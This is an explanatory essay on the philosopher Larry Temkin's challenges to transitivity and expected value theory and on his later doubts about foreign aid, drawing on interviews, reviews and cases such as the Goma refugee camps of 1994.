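# Larry Temkin's critique of effective altruism and the interviews on "Being Good in a World of Need"

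## Who Larry Temkin is and which interviews exist

Larry Temkin is an American moral philosopher and emeritus professor at Rutgers University in New Jersey. Philosophers know him mainly for his work on inequality and the structure of value. He is also a critic of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good.

For decades Temkin urged people to give to aid charities. He then came to doubt that such aid reliably does more good than harm, and in 2022 he published his doubts in *Being Good in a World of Need*. His case is partly practical and concerns what foreign aid does in badly governed places. It also draws on theoretical work he began in 1977 on whether "better than" works the way anyone trying to do the most good has to assume.

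### A career spent on equality and value

Temkin took his first degree at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, did graduate work at Oxford and Princeton, and received his doctorate from Princeton in 1983. He was Derek Parfit's first doctoral student, according to the interviewer Ben Yeoh on the site of his podcast, Then Do Better. Many philosophers rank Parfit, the British author of *Reasons and Persons*, among the greatest moral thinkers of his time. He and Temkin stayed close friends for some forty years, until Parfit's death in 2017. Temkin taught at Rice University, moved to Rutgers in 2000 and chaired its philosophy department from 2014 to 2017.

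Temkin has written three books. By his own account, *Inequality* (1993) took him fifteen years and *Rethinking the Good* (2012) took thirty. *Rethinking the Good* argues, among other things, that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. *Being Good in a World of Need* grew out of the Uehiro Lectures, which he gave at Oxford in 2017.

*Inequality* is the least discussed of the three in arguments about charity, but it shows how Temkin works. He asked when one situation is worse than another with respect to inequality, and found that the answer is often unclear. Most writers on equality ask instead whether it is desirable and, if so, what should be equal.

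Suppose a thousand people have only two levels of welfare, one unit apart. There could be a lone victim with everyone else well off, an even split, or a lone winner with 999 people badly off. Which case is the most unequal depends on how the complaints of the badly off are measured. If each person's complaint is the gap between them and the best-off person, the complaints total 1, 500 and 999, so the lone winner makes for the worst inequality. If complaints are measured from the average instead, the totals are about 1, 250 and 1, so the even split is the worst. If totals are ignored and only the distance of the worst-off below the average counts, the lone victim is the worst case, because the victim is almost a full unit below the average, whereas each of the 999 is a thousandth of a unit below it.

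Each of these ways of counting has some plausibility. Temkin distinguished at least eleven such aspects behind people's judgments, and concluded that equality is a complex notion concerned with how individuals fare relative to one another. The World Health Organization and the Gates Foundation adopted his individualistic approach to inequality in measuring the global burden of disease, according to his Rutgers University faculty page, *Larry S. Temkin*.

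He also defended equality against a well-known objection, which holds that blinding everyone who can see would make the sighted and the blind equal but benefit nobody, so it could not be an improvement in any respect. Temkin accepts that it would be better in one respect, equality, but thinks it would be terrible all things considered. He thinks the objection gets its force from the assumption that nothing matters except how well people's lives go. Most people do not seem to believe that, since they would think it bad if sinners fared better than saints, even if neither group was worse off for it.

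This reply reflects Temkin's pluralism, the view that several values, such as fairness, justice and welfare, matter in their own right and that people have to weigh them against one another. His 1983 dissertation contained an early form of what philosophers now call prioritarianism, the view that everyone should fare as well as possible but gains to the worse-off count for more. He kept that view but also continued to value equality, because he thinks only equality captures the unfairness of one person doing worse than another.

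Temkin is also a pluralist about how to live. He told Yeoh that a gymnast who excels on the parallel bars but is hopeless at everything else is not a great all-round gymnast, and that a good human life likewise needs more than one strength. "I love Derek, but I would never have wanted to be Derek," he said of Parfit, because he thought Parfit's single-minded devotion to philosophy left out much of what makes a life valuable. Someone who thinks this way could easily be uneasy with a movement whose central instruction is to do the *most* good.

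### Effective altruism and the drowning child

Effective altruism's best-known argument comes from *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, an essay the Australian philosopher Peter Singer published in 1972, before the movement began. He was responding to a crisis in 1971, when millions of refugees from East Bengal, now Bangladesh, were short of food, shelter and medical care, and rich countries were sending little.

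Singer started from the premise that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. To this he added a principle: if we can prevent something bad from happening without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. He illustrated the principle with what this literature calls the pond example. A man walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning in it. He ought to wade in and pull the child out. His clothes will get muddy, but that hardly matters next to a death. (In later retellings the passer-by ruins an expensive pair of shoes, which makes it easier to compare the cost with a donation.)

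Hardly anyone disagrees that a passer-by should save the child in the pond. To extend that duty to the refugees, Singer argued that two obvious differences between the cases don't matter morally. The first is distance, since a child's death is as bad ten thousand miles away as ten yards away. The second is the presence of other people who could help, since a passer-by who sees a crowd standing idle round the pond is still obliged to wade in. If Singer is right, giving to famine relief is a duty, and someone who buys new clothes to look smart instead has done wrong. The principle as stated requires the well-off to keep giving until giving more would mean a sacrifice comparable to the harm it prevents. Singer also offered a milder version, which asks people to prevent bad things only when they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Even this would change how most people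 in rich countries spend their money.

The argument also has an empirical step, which looked like the easy part in 1972. The man at the pond can see the child and knows that wading in will save it, whereas a donor knows neither the person in need nor what the money will do. Singer dealt with this briefly, writing that expert observers and supervisors from the relief organisations could direct aid to a refugee in Bengal almost as effectively as one could get it to somebody on one's own block. Much of Temkin's later criticism concerns this empirical step. He looks for disanalogies, or morally relevant differences, between the pond example and real aid, and the ones that trouble him have little to do with distance.

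Effective altruists adopted Singer's sense of obligation and also asked where the money should go. If one charity prevents far more suffering per dollar than another, choosing the less effective one leaves people to suffer whom the donor could have helped, even if the donor never learns who they are. Giving What We Can, which Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded in Oxford in 2009, asks its members to pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Over time, many in the movement also turned to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time.

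### A critic from the inside

For most of his career, Temkin supported the kind of charitable giving that effective altruists promote. He gave to aid charities, raised money for them, and spoke at the launches of Giving What We Can chapters. Unusually for a critic of effective altruism, he also helped train one of its leaders, Nick Beckstead, whose doctoral thesis he supervised. The thesis became one of the founding texts of longtermism. Beckstead was an early leading figure at the Centre for Effective Altruism and at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker close to the movement, and in 2022 he was running the charitable foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

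Temkin's history doesn't make his arguments any better, but it means critics can't dismiss him as someone who wants an excuse to keep his money or who never felt the force of the pond argument. The economist Tyler Cowen called him "mostly pro-EA" even after reading the 2022 book, in a blog post reproduced on Then Do Better. Temkin still thinks that a life spent looking after only oneself and one's family is not a good one, though he also thinks people are entitled to look after themselves and those they love.

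Cowen also reports that Temkin says he was intellectually complacent in his earlier decades about whether aid worked. If so, his years of advocacy are weak evidence that it did. He had accepted the moral argument and taken it more or less on trust that aid worked, as many philosophers did.

### 80,000 Hours and an interview that has not turned up

Readers who know the movement may expect to find Temkin on *The 80,000 Hours Podcast*, where he would have fitted in well, since Singer and Beckstead have both been guests. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives research and advice on careers, and is named after the rough number of working hours in a career. In an older recruitment notice, *Open position*, it counted itself part of the effective altruism community and, citing a survey of that community, called itself the largest single source of people getting involved. Its podcast consists mainly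 of long interviews, often of two and a half hours or more. An entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, dates the first episode to June 2017 and lists Robert (Rob) Wiblin as the principal host.

I found no 80,000 Hours interview with Temkin. The directory Pod.link lists the main 80,000 Hours feed from 1 May 2017 to 28 March 2025, and none of the titles include his name. His name is also missing from another third-party list, which covers the show's 200 latest entries from October 2021 to June 2026, and from TuneIn's list of recent episodes, which runs to 6 August 2026.

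An interview on 80,000 Hours' second feed, *80k After Hours*, is harder to rule out. That feed launched in 2022 for shortened interviews, staff conversations, outtakes, and staff appearances on other podcasts. Deezer's episode list for it shows no entry with Temkin between spring 2024 and mid-2025. Episodes from the feed's first two years or since mid-2025 remain unchecked, as do main-feed episodes after early August 2026. An interview in one of those periods seems unlikely, because a full interview with a philosopher of his standing would normally have gone out on the main feed, which had no such episode in the months after the book appeared. Without a page or transcript, there is no basis for attributing any question or answer to a Wiblin interview with Temkin.

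The show did cover related topics. The main 80,000 Hours list includes Beckstead in October 2017 on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction, and Singer in December 2019 on effective altruism and how his moral views had changed. In March 2022, around the time of Temkin's book, Karen Levy discussed fads and misaligned incentives in global development. That September, Andreas Mogensen discussed whether effective altruism is only for consequentialists, people who judge acts by their outcomes alone, and a year later Toby Ord spoke on the perils of maximising the good that you do. An episode on the ethics of foreign aid is less likely now, because 80,000 Hours had by late 2026 reorganised its work around the risks of artificial intelligence and was presenting the podcast as a show on that subject.

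### The interviews that do exist

Four recorded conversations with Temkin are available elsewhere. The earliest, a 2021 discussion with Friction available as a video and a podcast, is entirely about ideas from *Being Good in a World of Need* and predates the book's publication. Yeoh's followed in July 2022. Temkin has also appeared on the John Templeton Foundation's podcast, Templeton Ideas, and in December 2024 on the New Books Network, a group of podcasts in which authors discuss their recent books. Recordings of his 2017 Uehiro Lectures cover the material at length, though he revised some of the ideas between the lectures and the book.

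Yeoh's interview, at about three hours and roughly 30,000 words, is the fullest of these that comes with a transcript. The transcript is unedited and needs some care. For example, it has "accesses" where Temkin evidently says "excesses", in a complaint about the luxuries that rich societies pay for while they ration medical treatment. The book is the better authority on his considered position, but the interview is more useful for how he came to his views and for the people who argued with him along the way, among them Parfit and the economist Angus Deaton. Yeoh published it in two parts, the first mostly on transitivity and pluralism and the second on effective altruism. He marked the start of part two in the transcript with the word "rhubarb", so that readers can search for it and skip ahead.

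## 1977 to 2012: why "better than" may not be transitive

Temkin began to doubt whether "better than" is transitive in 1977, when he was a graduate student puzzling over Parfit's mere addition paradox, which concerns how to rank three possible populations. Parfit later discussed the paradox in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

### The mere addition paradox

Suppose that in outcome A there are a billion people, each with a welfare of 100. Outcome A+ has the same billion people at 100 and a second billion at 50, who live somewhere separate. The extra people have lives well worth living, and their existence costs the first group nothing. Outcome B has two billion people, all at 80. (The numbers are only illustrative.) Parfit gave strong arguments for three judgements:

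- A is better than B, because everyone in A has a better life than anyone in B. If extra numbers could make up for that loss, repeating the move would lead to a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit called the claim that such a population would be better than A the Repugnant Conclusion.
- B is better than A+, because its total welfare and average welfare are higher and everyone is equal.
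- A+ is not worse than A, because it differs only by the addition of people who are glad to be alive and harm nobody.

If "better than" is transitive, the first two judgements imply that A is better than A+, which contradicts the third. Parfit concluded that we must reject one of the three. Temkin found them all convincing and wondered whether the mistake was assuming transitivity.

Temkin recalls on Then Do Better that he took the idea to three leading moral philosophers. Thomas Nagel said he wouldn't understand what someone meant by such a claim. T. M. Scanlon told him that transitivity was true by definition. Parfit, whose paradox it was, said the idea couldn't be right. John Broome, an Oxford philosopher who had trained as an economist, later told him that a failure of transitivity was logically impossible.

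Temkin put the idea aside for some years and returned to it with encouragement from his students. He published it in a long article, *Intransitivity and the mere addition paradox* (1987). His impression from lecturing is that graduate students at the best departments are now quite ready to accept that transitivity might fail.

### From torture to mosquito bites

Anyone who finds it hard to judge outcomes that involve different people can dismiss the mere addition paradox. A later example avoids that objection because it involves only one person. Stuart Rachels devised the first version in 1993, prompted by Temkin's article, and Temkin developed it into what he calls a Spectrum Argument.

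The argument starts from two questions that Temkin has asked audiences for decades and sets out in full in *Rethinking the Good – A Small Taste* (2014). The first is whether it would be better to have a pain of a given intensity for a given time, or a slightly milder pain for two, three or five times as long. Nearly everyone prefers the shorter pain.

The second question compares two very long lives. One has fifteen mosquito bites a month throughout, plus two years of the most excruciating torture imaginable. After the torture, a pill erases the memory of it, and no other harm remains. The other life has sixteen bites a month and no torture. Nearly everyone prefers the life with sixteen bites, however long the lives last.

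Temkin estimates that well over 95% of the thousands of people he has asked give these answers, but a show of hands in a lecture room is weak evidence of what people in general believe. In *Vaulting Intuition* (2013), a critical review of Temkin's book, the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve wrote that he knew of only one relevant study. It concerned trade-offs between different people, and only a minority of respondents held both of the views that together produce the conflict.

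The conflict appears if the torture starts at an intensity of 100 and lasts two years, and each step cuts the intensity by 10% and doubles the duration.

| Steps taken | Intensity | Duration | Intensity × duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2 years | 200 |
| 1 | 90 | 4 years | 360 |
| 2 | 81 | 8 years | 648 |
| 10 | 35 | 2,048 years | about 71,000 |
| 20 | 12 | 2.1 million years | about 25 million |
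| 30 | 4.2 | 2.1 billion years | about 9 billion |
| 44 | 0.97 | 35 trillion years | about 34 trillion |

Each step multiplies the product of intensity and duration by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so each life looks worse than the one before it, which agrees with the usual answer to the first question. After 44 steps the pain is just under 1, which can stand for one extra mosquito bite a month. If "better than" is transitive, the 44 judgements imply that two years of torture are better than the extra bites. But the usual answer to the second question is that the bites are far better. So either one of the 44 judgements is wrong, or the judgement about the first and last lives is wrong, or transitivity fails.

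### Different comparisons, different factors

Temkin thinks people compare pains in two ways, each appropriate in different cases. When two pains are close in intensity, people use additive aggregation, which means adding up the harm, so the milder pain is worse if it lasts long enough. When they compare torture with mosquito bites, they use anti-additive aggregation. Torture ruins part of a life while mosquito bites barely affect it, so no number of bites outweighs the torture.

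If the factors that matter depend on which two options are being compared, there is no reason to expect "better than" to be transitive. A can be better than B on the factors relevant to comparing A with B, and B can be better than C on the factors relevant to comparing B with C. But other factors decide between A and C, so A may not be better than C.

This reflects a disagreement about the nature of goodness. On what Temkin calls the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on its own features, much as a person's height depends only on their body. Each outcome could then have a score, and "has a higher score than" is transitive. On the Essentially Comparative View, how much a feature counts can depend on what the outcome is compared with, so an outcome has no single score that applies in every comparison.

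The philosopher Richard Kraut gives a more ordinary example in his review of *Rethinking the Good*. Suppose team A always beats B through better pitching, B always beats C through better batting, and C always beats A through better strategy. It is then natural to say that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A.

Temkin's other well-known case, "lollipops for life", compares two worlds without relying on long durations. In the first, vast numbers of people have wonderful lives and lick many lollipops. In the second, each of them gets one more lick, but one innocent person spends years in agony and then dies. Simple addition implies that with enough people, the extra licks make the second world better. Most people reject this no matter how many people get the extra lick.

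Temkin explains this with an analogy. Enough straw will break a camel's back, but not if each straw is blown away before the next is added. Licks enjoyed by different people never add up within any one person's life, and he thinks the same is true of bites whose itch fades before the next one arrives. The analogy makes it plausible that trivial harms don't accumulate in the way that matters, but it doesn't show where in the torture sequence pains stop being trivial.

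Temkin once concluded that "better than" is not transitive, but he now thinks that was too strong. He says he has a set of impossibility arguments, in which several very plausible claims cannot all be true, and he compares himself to a juggler who must drop a ball but can't bear to lose any of them. *The Costs of Transitivity* (2015) accepts that the beliefs conflict but keeps transitivity in nearly every case; the troubling exception is an example involving infinity. Kraut, by contrast, finds the supposed *necessity* of transitivity the most doubtful claim in the set.

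### Expected value and its axioms

Transitivity matters outside philosophy because the standard theory of rational choice depends on it. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

A 10% chance of saving a hundred lives, with a 90% chance of saving nobody, has an expected value of ten lives saved. Effective altruists and longtermists often reason this way. Expected utility theory is the more general claim that a rational person's preferences between gambles follow a sum of this kind, for some way of assigning numbers to outcomes. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a short book defending the theory, derives it from four axioms:

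- **Completeness:** of any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if someone prefers X to Y and Y to Z, they prefer X to Z.
- **Independence:** if someone prefers X to Y, they also prefer a gamble with some chance of X to the same gamble with Y in its place.
- **Continuity:** if someone prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good to them as getting Y for certain.

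*Rethinking the Good* challenges completeness and continuity as well as transitivity. Temkin argues that some options are not fully comparable, which would violate completeness. To challenge continuity, he compares three lives: a long, healthy one on $1,000,001 a year, the same life on $1,000,000, and a short life in misery and poverty. Continuity requires that, at some odds, a person with the second life would risk the third for a chance at one more dollar a year. Temkin denies that it could be irrational to refuse this gamble at any odds.

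Voorhoeve replies that the chance of misery can be as close to zero as one likes, and that people have a poor grasp of tiny probabilities. That seems a fair answer, since people do run minute risks of death for small gains, for example when they cross a road to buy a coffee. In *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005) examined an earlier argument by Temkin that anyone who lets chances of small gains make up for risks of small losses must also let them make up for risks of huge losses. They found a flaw in the argument but also a better proof, and thought it harder to say what follows from the result.

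Expected utility theory implies each of the four axioms, so if any of them fails, the theory fails as a general account of rational preference. A failure of transitivity would be the most damaging. If A is better than B, B is better than C and C is better than A, no assignment of numbers can represent that ranking, and no one can follow the rule "choose the best", because every option is worse than one of the others.

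Even everyday shortcuts would become unreliable. Someone choosing among seven cars may compare them two at a time and discard the loser each time, which works only if no discarded car could beat the eventual winner. The theory is still useful, and Temkin calls it extremely powerful. For example, choosing to save five people rather than one from the same illness raises none of these problems.

### Is transitivity part of what "better" means?

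Broome objected, as Scanlon did at first, that "better" works like "taller", so anyone who denies that it is transitive has misunderstood the word. Temkin grants that people may use "better" in a sense that is transitive by definition. He is interested in another sense, in which A is better than B if, from an impartial point of view and given everything relevant to comparing them, there is most reason to rank A above B. Whether that relation is transitive depends on whether the Internal Aspects View is true, which a definition can't settle. This is a good reply to the bare claim about meaning, but it doesn't answer two more developed objections.

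One reply accepts that value can depend on the alternatives but keeps transitivity. Suppose we should save ten thousand people from a considerable impairment rather than one person from death, and billions from a very slight impairment rather than the ten thousand, but the one person rather than the billions. These judgments seem to form a cycle. Voorhoeve suggests that the billions have a relevant claim when the alternative is preventing considerable impairments, but not when it is preventing a death. Helping the billions is then a different option in each comparison, so there is no cycle. Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, also argues that Temkin's picture of value gives intransitivity very little support.

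Temkin answers that describing options this finely gives up what made transitivity useful, which was that we could find the best option by comparing fixed alternatives in pairs. Voorhoeve thinks the main point of transitivity is to avoid dead ends in which every choice is wrong, and his approach does avoid them. But if he is right, and if the example is about which outcome is better rather than about what people owe one another, nobody can say how good an outcome is without knowing what else was possible. That is already a large departure from the view that each outcome has one fixed value.

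*The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (Nebel 2018) raises the other objection. It starts with a life that is neutral overall because three years of ecstasy balance one year of agony. Each later life has the same ecstasy, but its pain is slightly milder and lasts twice as long as in the life before. After a few steps, the life is bad overall. Anything worse than something bad is also bad, so if each life is worse than the one before, all the lives after that point are bad too, including the last, which combines the ecstasy with a very long, mild ache. But by Temkin's reasoning the first life is worse than the last, so it must also be bad, which contradicts the assumption that it is neutral.

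Nebel's argument does not assume transitivity. To reject the argument, a defender of Temkin's cycle would have to say that something can be worse than a bad thing without being bad, or that nothing is good or bad at all. Both claims are much harder to accept than a puzzle about rankings, and this seems to be the most serious problem for anyone who wants to give up transitivity.

### Can anyone judge 35 trillion years?

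The last life in the torture sequence lasts about 2,500 times as long as the universe has existed. Voorhoeve doubts that people can judge such a life or care about it as their own, since their memories and character would change beyond recognition. Temkin replies that a short sequence might be enough. Seven steps of two inches separate a very short man from a very tall one, so perhaps seven small steps could lead from one year of torture to 128 years of mosquito bites. But reducing the pain from 100 to 1 on the scale used above, in seven equal proportional steps, means nearly halving it each time. That is no longer a slight reduction, and it is far less obvious that the milder pain would be worse if it lasted twice as long.

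Voorhoeve also suspects a bias. When two options are similar in one respect, people tend to overlook it and concentrate on the other. Neighbouring lives contain similar pains, so people focus on duration, but when they compare the first and last lives, they focus on the difference in intensity. Temkin asks in reply whether Voorhoeve would really choose four years of pain at −596 over two years at −597. Surely he would not, but with steps that small the sequence again runs far beyond any imaginable lifetime, and Voorhoeve claims only that at least one judgement in the cycle is unreliable.

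A related worry is that the reductions might have to keep shrinking, so that the sequence never reaches a mosquito bite, just as Achilles never catches the tortoise in Zeno's paradox. Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, answers this worry by requiring every reduction to be the same size, and adds that people can probably distinguish only finitely many levels of pain.

Temkin's better answer to the problem of duration is to spread the harm over many people living at the same time, so that no one has to live for trillions of years. In one of his examples, ten people are very seriously depressed six days a week, then fifty are slightly less depressed five days a week, and so on until an enormous number feel pretty down once a month. But the numbers of people still become huge, and psychologists have found that people undervalue saving large numbers of people.

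### Three trades and sixty dollars

Economists have a practical objection. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and starts with A.

1. They pay $20 to swap A for C, which they prefer.
2. They pay $20 to swap C for B, which they prefer.
3. They pay $20 to swap B for A, which they prefer.

They now have A again but are $60 poorer, and the trader can start over. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the victim is a new professor, the trader is a dean, and the options are three contracts that trade salary against rank.

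A victim who foresees all three offers can escape by stopping at C. But *Money-Pump Arguments* describes another arrangement in which even a victim with foresight pays. The trader first asks for a fee to let the victim keep A and leave. If the victim refuses, the trader will offer B for A, and if they refuse that, C for A. The victim knows they would accept C at the last stage, so the second stage is a choice between B and C, and they would take B. The first stage is therefore a choice between B and A minus the fee. They prefer A even with the fee, so they pay, although they could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

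Temkin argues in his book that being open to this sort of exploitation is not enough to make someone irrational, and Voorhoeve, usually a critic, is sympathetic. Kraut adds that good practical reasons for disliking cycles don't show that cycles are impossible. That is correct up to a point, because the trades concern preferences and Temkin's claim is about value. But Temkin defines "better" by what there is most reason to rank higher, so he can't easily separate the two. If value is cyclic, someone who follows their reasons will have cyclic preferences.

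Temkin thinks cycles occur in ordinary life. He once had to choose among a fireplace for $800, a double-sided one for $1,100 and no fireplace. The double-sided one seemed worth the extra $300, and the plain one seemed worth $800, but $1,100 seemed too much for something he would rarely use. Kraut suspects he didn't know how much he would enjoy each one, which is the more likely explanation.

### Cowen's alternative

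In *Rethinking the Good, by Larry Temkin* (Marginal Revolution, 2012), Tyler Cowen accepts much of the critique but avoids cycles. He thinks value belongs to whole situations and can't be built up from small units of welfare. We can make some broad comparisons, such as that one society is better than another, but many finer ones have no right answer. He writes that ranking is "a luxury, occasionally available". On this view, transitivity can hold even though completeness fails.

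Temkin criticises holistic views in the book. According to Cowen, one of his worries is that a view that multiplies values together would count two bad things as a good one, because two negative numbers multiplied give a positive. Cowen replies that the scale is arbitrary enough that negative numbers never arise. Temkin also doubts that anyone can work out a coherent non-numerical account that keeps what is attractive in the Internal Aspects View.

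Cowen's position requires giving up less than accepting a cycle does, and it fits the common experience of not knowing how to compare very different things. He admits that it has a serious drawback, because many policy questions would then have no answer even in principle. He also has to explain the torture sequence. If transitivity holds and the mosquito bites really are better than the torture, at least one of the 44 steps must have either no right answer or the opposite answer from the one people give. People find this hard to believe of any particular step, especially the first, which goes from two years of torture to four years of torture almost as bad.

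## 2015 to 2019: the doubts about foreign aid and the first replies

For most of his life, Temkin saw no conflict between his philosophy and his giving. He met his wife in 1971 on a 31-mile sponsored walk against hunger. As a young professor at Rice University, he sponsored an Oxfam club. When his course covered obligations to the needy, he left the room while students donated anonymously, and he and his wife matched the total. In some years the collection raised more than $10,000.

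Angus Deaton, a Princeton economist who won the Nobel prize in 2015, would tell Temkin over lunch or at conferences on global health that people like Peter Singer were doing more harm than good. Temkin liked and respected Deaton but thought the claim preposterous.

### The dinner of 3 April 2016

Temkin told the John Templeton Foundation's podcast that he changed his mind at a dinner party he gave on 3 April 2016. His guests included Deaton, Parfit and the Oxford moral philosopher Jeff McMahan. Deaton made his case again, and Parfit and McMahan told Deaton it couldn't be true.

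As the host, Temkin mostly listened. He recalled on Then Do Better that his two friends gave Deaton, almost word for word, the answers he himself had always given. Their agreement would usually have reassured him, but the dispute was about what aid agencies in Africa were achieving, and Deaton was the only one of the four who had studied that.

This was a good reason for Temkin to lose confidence in his own view, but not to adopt Deaton's, and he didn't adopt it. He lay awake inventing variations on the pond example, twenty or more by his own count. By morning he had decided to change the planned subject of his forthcoming Uehiro Lectures, which had been justice, inequality and global health. He also had to start reading development economics, whereas for his first two books, he says, he had mostly sat and thought.

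He gave the lectures in Oxford on 6, 8 and 10 November 2017, and the abstracts in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *2017 Lectures* already list many of the disanalogies in the later book. His 2019 article *Being Good in a World of Need*, based on the third lecture, has the same main title as the book.

### The tyrant on the bridge

In several of Temkin's altered cases, the rescuer can reach the child in the pond only by crossing a bridge that a tyrant controls. In one version, the tyrant demands a gun, which he will use to shoot five other people. In milder versions, he wants ammunition, or money that the rescuer knows he will spend on weapons. In another, someone threw the child in and now makes the rescuer pay. Temkin thinks the rescuer must save the child in a few of these cases and must not in many others. He finds some unclear. So anyone who uses the pond case to argue for donating first has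 to find out which version real aid resembles.

The demand for money has the most obvious counterparts. Officials can sell aid agencies permits, tax them, make them hire the regime's supporters, or take kickbacks from the people the agencies help. Temkin's most striking example is Syria, where the government made UN agencies change money at an official rate far below the market rate. By his account, it kept 51 cents of every aid dollar at one point. He says he can tolerate officials who only enrich themselves, but he worries about those who spend the money on repression.

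Sometimes aid supplies fighters directly. *Alms Dealers* (Gourevitch, 2010), a *New Yorker* essay on the journalist Linda Polman's book *The Crisis Caravan*, gives several of her examples. In the early 1980s, aid sustained fugitive Khmer Rouge killers in camps on the Thai border, where they recovered before fighting in Cambodia for another ten years. In Ethiopia and Somalia, governments fed their armies with food aid sent in response to famines that those governments had helped to cause.

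In a passage from his book that Tyler Cowen quotes on Marginal Revolution, Temkin argues that if aid rewards the people who caused the suffering, it may encourage them, and other powerful people who see them profit, to cause more. Polman's most disturbing evidence is from a former rebel leader in Sierra Leone, who told her that foreigners had come only because his side cut off so many people's hands. He was explaining away atrocities, however, which makes him a poor witness to his own motives. The country's truth commission did hear testimony that rebels and soldiers had discussed how amputations drew press coverage, but that concerns publicity more than aid.

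Aid can also do harm without anyone acting badly. Aid agencies pay better than poor governments do, so they attract good doctors, nurses, engineers and teachers, some of whom take jobs as drivers or clerks. When an agency leaves, its former staff may emigrate rather than return to a public hospital. Temkin doesn't claim that the net effect must be negative, and he notes that emigrants send money home. He objects that charities count only the patients in their own clinics, and that nobody tracks what happens to patients at the hospitals that lost staff.

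Charities also have little reason to look for such losses, since they depend on donors, and Temkin thinks some cover up the harm they do find. He cites the scandal over prostitution at Oxfam, a charity he had supported for decades. Outside evaluators may also be unable to detect some bad effects. These are reasons to distrust favourable reports, but they don't show how large the hidden harms are.

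### Goma, 1994

Temkin's worst case is Goma, a town in eastern Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo. In the spring and early summer of 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda murdered hundreds of thousands of people, most of them Tutsi. When a Tutsi-led army defeated the government responsible, its leaders, soldiers and militias fled along with huge numbers of Hutu civilians. From 14 to 17 July, between 500,000 and 800,000 people settled in and around Goma, according to a chronology by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, 2019). The first cholera cases followed on 19 July.

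That month cholera killed an estimated 12,000 refugees, far more than doctors expected with treatment centres in place, according to *Why treatment centres failed to prevent cholera deaths among Rwandan refugees* (1995), a study in *The Lancet*. Later that year, *Rwanda Gangs Take Over, Aid Groups Retreat* in *The Moscow Times* gave an estimate of 50,000 deaths in the camps, which presumably includes deaths from other causes.

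Around 250 international organisations then spent more than $2 million a day on relief, according to *Belief in relief*, a review of Polman's book. By about November, someone had counted 976 bars and brothels in the camps.

The former leaders had rebuilt their state in the camps. UNHCR's *The Rwandan genocide and its aftermath*, a history by the UN refugee agency, describes tents laid out to mirror Rwanda's administrative districts and calls the leaders' presence a government in exile. In November 1994 aid workers reported in MSF's *Breaking the Cycle* that community leaders, many of them suspected of taking part in the genocide, controlled the distribution of relief and often diverted it. UNHCR could not carry out a census, and evidence was growing that militias were using the camps as training bases.

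People who saw this firsthand still disagreed about whether to stay. MSF's French section left the camps in Zaire in November 1994 and those in Tanzania in December, once the medical emergency had passed. The Belgian, Dutch and Spanish sections stayed because they thought the refugees still needed help. The Belgians tried to reduce the leaders' control over the aid, and the Dutch documented the abuses to press governments to act. Little improved, and in July 1995 the Belgian and Dutch sections decided to leave too.

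Temkin calls Goma perhaps the worst ethical disaster in the history of international aid. It is good evidence that aid can sustain killers on a large scale, but little evidence of how often that happens, because few aid projects serve a population that a defeated army has led into exile. The aid at Goma was also emergency relief, which Temkin still supports, and he continues to give to Doctors Without Borders.

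### Aid and the taxpayer

Deaton's own argument is more general, because it could apply to honest charities in countries at peace. He thinks that poor countries develop only if their governments respond to what citizens need and want, and that aid makes governments less responsive.

A government that depends on taxes has to give people something in return, or they will avoid paying and may try to replace it. When much of its money comes from abroad, the government needs its citizens less, and they have less standing to complain about how it spends money they didn't provide. If foreign charities run the clinics and schools, the government can neglect both and blame the charities for what goes wrong. Its officials learn to please donors rather than citizens. Countries rich in oil or minerals often have a similar problem, because their rulers can fund themselves from exports.

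In *The Great Escape* (2013), Deaton accepted that aid had paid for useful roads, dams and clinics, but he wrote that "aid compromises institutions, it contaminates local politics, and it undermines democracy." If bad institutions keep countries poor, large amounts of aid could prolong the poverty they are meant to relieve. He thought this might explain why he found no overall benefit when he compared the aid countries had received with how well they had developed.

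Temkin takes Deaton's argument seriously but replies that countries where many people urgently need help usually have bad governments already. The choice may therefore be between helping people under an unresponsive government and leaving them to suffer under the same one. Deaton's advice follows only if governments would improve once the aid stopped. Temkin thinks that is possible, but risky to count on when the people who would suffer if it didn't happen are already desperate.

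### Each donor and all donors

An effective altruist might reply that donors should choose charities that do more good than harm. Temkin thinks this could fail because of what Parfit called an each-we dilemma, in which each person does what is best but together they make things worse. For example, self-interested fishermen who each catch as much as they can may destroy the stock. Temkin argues that people trying to do good can face the same problem.

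In his example, a woman called Uhuru sees a child drowning in a reservoir that supplies water to a million people. If she stops to take off her watch, the child will suffer severe brain damage. If she dives in wearing it, the battery will leak a trace of poison into everyone's water. The poison may do slightly more total harm than the brain damage would, but no one will notice their share of it. On the anti-additive view that Temkin defended in *Rethinking the Good*, she should dive straight in. But if 30,000 other people face the same choice and reason the same way, the water may become so toxic that the result is worse than 30,000 cases of brain damage.

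A donation might work like the watch. It may save a life and weaken a government's accountability by an amount too small to measure, while all the donations together weaken it a great deal. This would explain how Deaton can admit that particular charities do good and still urge people not to fund them.

MacAskill (2019) defended the movement he had helped to found in *Aid Scepticism and Effective Altruism*. He pointed out that Uhuru's case assumes both that each act does more total harm than good and that many small harms can't outweigh a few large ones. If a typical donation to a good charity does more total good than harm, a million such donations will too. Clark and Pummer questioned the second assumption in *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism*, and MacAskill agreed with them that it conflicts with treating everyone impartially.

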